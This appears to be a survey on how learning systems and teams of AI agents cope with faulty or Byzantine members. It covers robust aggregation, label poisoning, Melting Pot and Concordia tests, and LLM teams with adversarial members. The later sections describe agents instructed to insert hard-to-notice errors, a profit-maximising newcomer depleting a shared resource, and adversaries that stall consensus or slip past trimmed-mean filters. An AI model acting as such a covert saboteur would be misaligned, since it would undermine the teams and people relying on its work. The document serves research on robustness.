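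A learning rule's stability is how much the model's loss can change when one honest training example changes. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do poorly on data it has not seen. Suppose *t* of the *n* agents are faulty, the losses are convex, and the rule is optimal on the training data. Agents with corrupted data then worsen stability by an amount proportional to *t*/(*n* − *t*). Byzantine agents can worsen it by an amount proportional to √(*t*/(*n* − 2*t*)), at least when they make up a third or more of the population. With 49 faulty agents out of 100, the first expression is 0.96 and the second is 4.9.

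Byzantine agents can do this because they see all messages. In the proof, they send moderate values until they notice that a single honest example has changed, and then switch to enormous ones. An agent with corrupted data has to keep the same data, so it cannot react in this way. Boudou and colleagues have no equally strong lower bound for smaller groups of Byzantine agents.

Plain averaging may even beat the robust rules when data are wrong only in their labels. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, consider agents who follow the protocol but have mislabelled examples, such as spam marked as legitimate email. In the models they study, wrong labels can distort a gradient only by a limited amount. If the honest agents' data differ enough from one another, the plain mean has the smallest possible error up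 to a constant factor, whatever the share of agents with mislabelled data.

This can happen in the group where three agents prefer 0 and one prefers 9. If a fifth agent has wrong labels that make it prefer 0 as well, the plain mean is 1.8, reasonably close to the honest agents' optimum of 2.25. The trimmed mean is 0, because it discards the estimate from the one honest agent with unusual data.

The advantage can be larger in networks. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) find that when agents hold very different data, the error of a suitably weighted mean grows with the square of the mislabelling agents' share of the whole network. The error of the best rule that always follows a unanimous honest majority grows with the square of the mislabelling agents' largest share of any honest agent's neighbourhood, counting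 the honest agent itself. In one of their test networks, a single mislabelling agent made up a tenth of the network but a third of some neighbourhoods, so the squared neighbourhood share was about 11 times the squared network share.

Peng and colleagues trained digit classifiers on this network, with one digit per agent and one agent that reversed its labels. The weighted mean did better than the five robust rules they compared it with, but robust rules did slightly better when all agents had similar data. These results apply only to agents that follow the protocol, because an agent that refused to update would still pull a plain average all the way to its own value.

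### Why the limit depends on honest agents

The error budget in games and the breakdown point both limit the fraction of deviating agents. In the three-action game, a few fixed players do not close the gap between the best action and the next best, so learners choose as before. A pooled estimate, however, can take any value, so even a small disturbance may move it. Redundancy prevents this by ensuring that the honest agents' data give the same answer even after the group has ignored some of those agents.

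A learner in a game also never has to decide which agents to believe, because it can judge each action by its own payoffs. The number of deviators it can tolerate depends on how sensitive those payoffs are to the behaviour of others. An agent that pools estimates, however, needs information that only the other agents have, and faulty reports are harder to detect when the honest agents differ more from one another.

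For the same reason, a larger population does not always help. Suppose 30 honest agents have informative data and 30 faulty agents contradict them. Adding 940 honest agents whose data are irrelevant to the question reduces the faulty share from 50 to 3 percent. But *B*² rises from 0 to about 31, the breakdown point also falls to 3 percent, and the group still cannot tell which 30 agents to believe.

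## Experiments with trained agents and language models

Few convergence theorems or regret bounds apply to modern AI agents, because their policies are neural networks, their actions change the situations they face later, and they often work in small groups. In a team of four, one deviator is a quarter of the population, far more than the 6.7 percent that the error budget allowed in the three-action game. Researchers therefore place deviators among trained agents and measure how the others perform.

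These agents have usually stopped learning by the time they meet a deviator. Reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network's weights during training, and the testers then freeze them. A language model's weights are frozen too, although it can respond to the text in its context. Both kinds of agent may react to a deviator, but only in ways that their training made possible.

### Strangers with fixed policies

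Melting Pot tests whether trained agents can interact successfully with players they did not meet in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes the original version, which had about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has more than 250, set in over 50 simple video-game worlds. Researchers can train their agents in a world for as long as they like, but the test adds unfamiliar bots, sometimes as a minority of the players and sometimes as a majority.

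The bots have frozen policies, but unlike the fixed players in earlier sections, they can react to what they see. For example, one bot cleans up a shared area only when others do.

In one world, 16 players plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a colour ripen faster the more of that colour there are, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an evenly mixed one. Players receive 2 points for a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. One scenario places four trained agents who prefer red among twelve bots who mostly plant green. Even for a player who prefers red, an all-green field yields 2.25 times as many points as an evenly mixed one, so the four do best by going along with the bots. Another scenario places two bots among fourteen trained agents.

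The 2022 agents often performed poorly with unfamiliar agents. In several groups of worlds, they scored little better than agents acting at random. In one cooking scenario, the random agent outscored all the trained ones because, unlike them, it didn't interfere with the competent bots.

Agapiou and colleagues also trained agents to maximise the group's average reward instead of their own. These prosocial agents did worse overall than selfish ones, but in the game that depends on cleaning, only they learned to do significantly better than random. A population whose aim differs from the expected one can therefore be more or less robust, depending on the game.

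*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8 of 23 teams in a 2023 contest beat the best earlier agents across 51 unseen scenarios, with 7 to 16 players in each world. However, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation. The winner had also written a policy by hand for particular worlds. High scores in this contest are therefore weak evidence that agents can adapt to strangers.

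The contest scores are averages over many scenarios, so they do not measure how losses grow with the share of bots. Trivedi and colleagues do warn that one agent taking too much of a shared resource may do no harm in a large group, but many doing so at once can be disastrous. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) still uses the general design, evaluating learners in Melting Pot worlds alongside teammates with fixed, pre-trained policies.

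*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest for language models, held in 2024. Its agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between villages. The unfamiliar players included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators, and were again either a minority or a majority. All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code around it.

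The average score was 0.426 on a scale from a theoretical minimum of 0 to a theoretical maximum of 1. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational" baseline agent. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents need these skills to change a stubborn player's mind or limit the damage it does.

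These scores do not measure how much the unfamiliar players harmed the group, because the contest did not run the same scenarios without them. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so their agents may have been too specialised, and stronger models may do better.

### Working out which teammate is faulty

In cooperative reinforcement learning, all agents share one reward, so a faulty teammate harms everyone. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats each agent's type, cooperative or adversarial, as unknown to its teammates, who have to infer it. The paper assumes that at most one agent is adversarial and that this agent stays adversarial for the whole episode.

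For example, suppose two agents can earn 10 by lifting a crate together, or one can earn 4 by working alone. One time in five, the partner is faulty and does not help. An agent that always assumes its partner is faulty works alone and earns 4. An agent that always tries to lift the crate averages 8. An agent that could recognise a faulty partner straight away would work alone only in those cases and average 8.8.

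Li and colleagues give each agent an extra neural network that estimates the others' types from what the agent has seen. They prove that an agent that keeps updating its beliefs correctly will eventually do at least as well against the worst adversary as one that relies only on the initial probabilities. The agents' policies are frozen during the test, so they can change their beliefs about a teammate but not how they act on those beliefs.

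The experiments used a simple matrix game, a foraging task with four agents, and a StarCraft battle in which four soldiers fight three enemies. In each environment, an adversary trained to exploit the frozen policies controlled one agent. The agents that inferred types scored close to the maximum in all three environments and about as well as agents that knew the true types. When no agent was adversarial, they also cooperated about as well as ordinary agents.

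Li and colleagues also tried milder disturbances, such as a teammate that acts at random, much like an agent playing a fixed mixed strategy. Averaged over all the disturbances, their method beat the alternatives by about 6 percent in the matrix game and in foraging, and by 25 percent in StarCraft.

Some of the older methods amplified the damage done by an adversarial agent. In one battle, the adversary in a team of four walked away and two teammates followed it, leaving one soldier to face all three enemies.

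The team had some margin in this battle because its three remaining soldiers could still match the three enemies. Every test had only one adversary, so the results do not show whether adding a second would sharply increase losses.

In a team of four, an agent's best action can depend on which teammate is faulty, so the agent may need to identify the deviator, unlike a stage learner in a large game. Research on ad hoc teamwork also studies cooperation with unknown partners, but usually assumes the partners share the agent's goal.

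### One faulty member in a team of language models

Teams of language models often divide a task into roles, such as writing a program and testing it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six such teams, which had two to five agents. The other agents did not know about the fault and could respond only to the messages they received. All the teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are now old models.

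In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all agents talk to each other. In a hierarchical team, one agent oversees others who discuss the task among themselves. Scores ranged from 0 to 100.

| Team structure | Faulty share of the team | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20% or 33% | 23.7 |
| Flat | 20% to 50% | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 25% or 33% | 5.5 |

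The share of faulty agents does not explain these differences, since linear teams lost more than four times as much performance as hierarchical teams with similar shares. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent at the top of a hierarchy sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one, whereas in a linear team errors pass from one agent to the next. The comparison is somewhat uneven because one linear and one flat system did only programming, where faults reduced scores by 22.6, compared with 9.9 in mathematics and 4.7 in translation.

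The deviator's position mattered, as it did in the non-anonymous ladder game. In two systems tested on programming, scores were about four or five points lower when the faulty agent assigned the work than when it carried it out.

Huang and colleagues inserted errors into a set proportion of an agent's messages, making it similar to a fixed player who errs at a constant rate. They also tested adversarial agents, which were instructed to make errors that were hard to notice. Inserted errors lowered scores by about 12 points with GPT-3.5 and 11 with GPT-4o. Adversarial agents lowered them by 11 points with GPT-3.5 and 18 with GPT-4o. Upgrading every agent to the stronger model therefore did not make the team safer from an adversary, since the adversary also became more capable.

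More errors sometimes did less harm. When the researchers increased the share of wrong lines in a faulty message from 40 to 60 percent, three systems performed better because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for a correction. Inserting errors also raised some scores above those of a team without faults. In one case, an agent asked for a correction to an obvious inserted mistake, and the correction also removed an older mistake that nobody had noticed.

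Teams recovered most of their losses when agents could challenge the work they received and an extra agent checked every message. In one linear team, an adversarial agent lowered the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3, and both measures together raised it to 75.0.

### A greedy newcomer at a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates five language-model agents that share a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons, so from a full lake the agents can catch 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a polluted river but use the same arithmetic.

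The lake's state carries errors from one month to the next, whereas stage learners start fresh with each stage's payoffs. Suppose four agents always catch 10 tons each, and the fifth always catches the amount shown below.

| Fifth agent's monthly catch | Fish at the start of month 2 | Fish at the start of month 3 | First month with too few fish for everyone's catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | Never |
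| 11 tons | 98 | 94 | 6 |
| 12 tons | 96 | 88 | 5 |
| 20 tons | 80 | 40 | 3 |

If one of the five agents takes an extra ton of fish a month, the lake is empty within half a year. The shortfall more than doubles each month, because the missing fish would have bred and the agent keeps taking too much. The other four can prevent this by reducing their combined catch by one ton a month. In this game, the loss depends much more on whether the others respond than on how greedy the fifth agent is.

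Piatti and colleagues tested such a response with GPT-4o, the best model they had tried. Four agents had three months to establish a sustainable routine. A newcomer, making up 20 percent of the enlarged group, then joined them. It was told to maximise its own profit and knew nothing of what had happened before, so it was a differently motivated agent rather than a fixed player.

The resource lasted the full 12 months in 33.3 percent of runs with the newcomer, compared with 53.3 percent for ordinary groups of five. With 15 runs in each condition, this is a difference of five runs versus eight, which could easily be due to chance. The drop in the average agent's total catch, from 66.0 to 34.8, is much clearer. Catch therefore fell by nearly half when 20 percent of the agents deviated, but the experiment included only one newcomer, so it cannot show whether the loss would jump at some larger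 number.

In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to cooperate. In one, it caught a lot in its first month, then gradually reduced its catch after discussions with the group. No agent's weights changed, so both the persuasion and the response to it happened in context. A player with a permanently fixed catch would have been harder to deal with, because the others could only have adjusted their own catches to compensate.

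In groups without a newcomer, being able to talk reduced overuse by 21 percent. These groups also lasted longer when the researchers told each agent how much the group could take before the resource shrank and asked it to consider what would happen if everyone took more. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the same setup, in which all agents run the same model. Sharing a model could make it easier for them to agree on a norm than it would be for agents from different developers. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses the simulation to study how agents govern themselves as the resource runs out.

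### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested language models on a much simpler task, agreeing on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round they proposed numbers, explained their choices and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

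Even without adversaries, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended with all agents agreeing on a number that one of them had started with. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs and the smaller one in 15.8 percent. Warning the larger model that adversaries might be present, when none were, reduced its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

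Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to a group of eight honest agents, so that adversaries made up between a ninth and a third of the total. The adversaries could change their proposals and arguments every round. A single adversary was enough to make the success rate collapse, so the loss was not proportional to the number of adversaries. The groups usually failed by running out of time and rarely agreed on a wrong number. With one adversary, the eight honest agents could still supply the six votes needed to stop, so the voting rule alone does not explain the failures.

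Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared a similar game with the theory of Byzantine agreement. In that theory, a suitable algorithm can always reach agreement if fewer than a third of the agents are adversarial, so 15 honest agents should be able to withstand up to seven adversaries. The honest agents used a very small model (3 billion parameters) and saw only the previous round's proposals.

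| Adversaries | Share of the group | Success in 10 rounds | Success in 20 rounds | Success in 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 12% | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| 6 | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 38% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only ten runs, which probably explains why the results for two adversaries vary so much. But six adversaries prevented agreement completely, although in theory agreement is possible with seven. More time did not help. The honest agents could not have learned whom to distrust because they had no record of earlier rounds.

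Discarding the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, the same idea as the trimmed mean, raised success to between 90 and 100 percent. Without adversaries, it raised success from 60 to 100 percent, so the honest agents caused some of the original failures. The adversaries pushed for very high or very low numbers, which are easy to discard. Anand and Pappas note that proposals closer to those of the honest agents could get past this defence.

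Some systems let one agent, the leader, propose an answer for the others to accept or reject. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a faulty leader forces the group to start again with a new one. If the group picks each leader at random, it needs an average of 1.5 attempts to find an honest one when a third of its members are faulty, and two attempts when half are. In the paper's proposed alternative, all agents submit answers and a separate group of evaluators scores them. Combining the scores with a robust average avoids the delay, but the protection holds only while a majority of the evaluators are honest.
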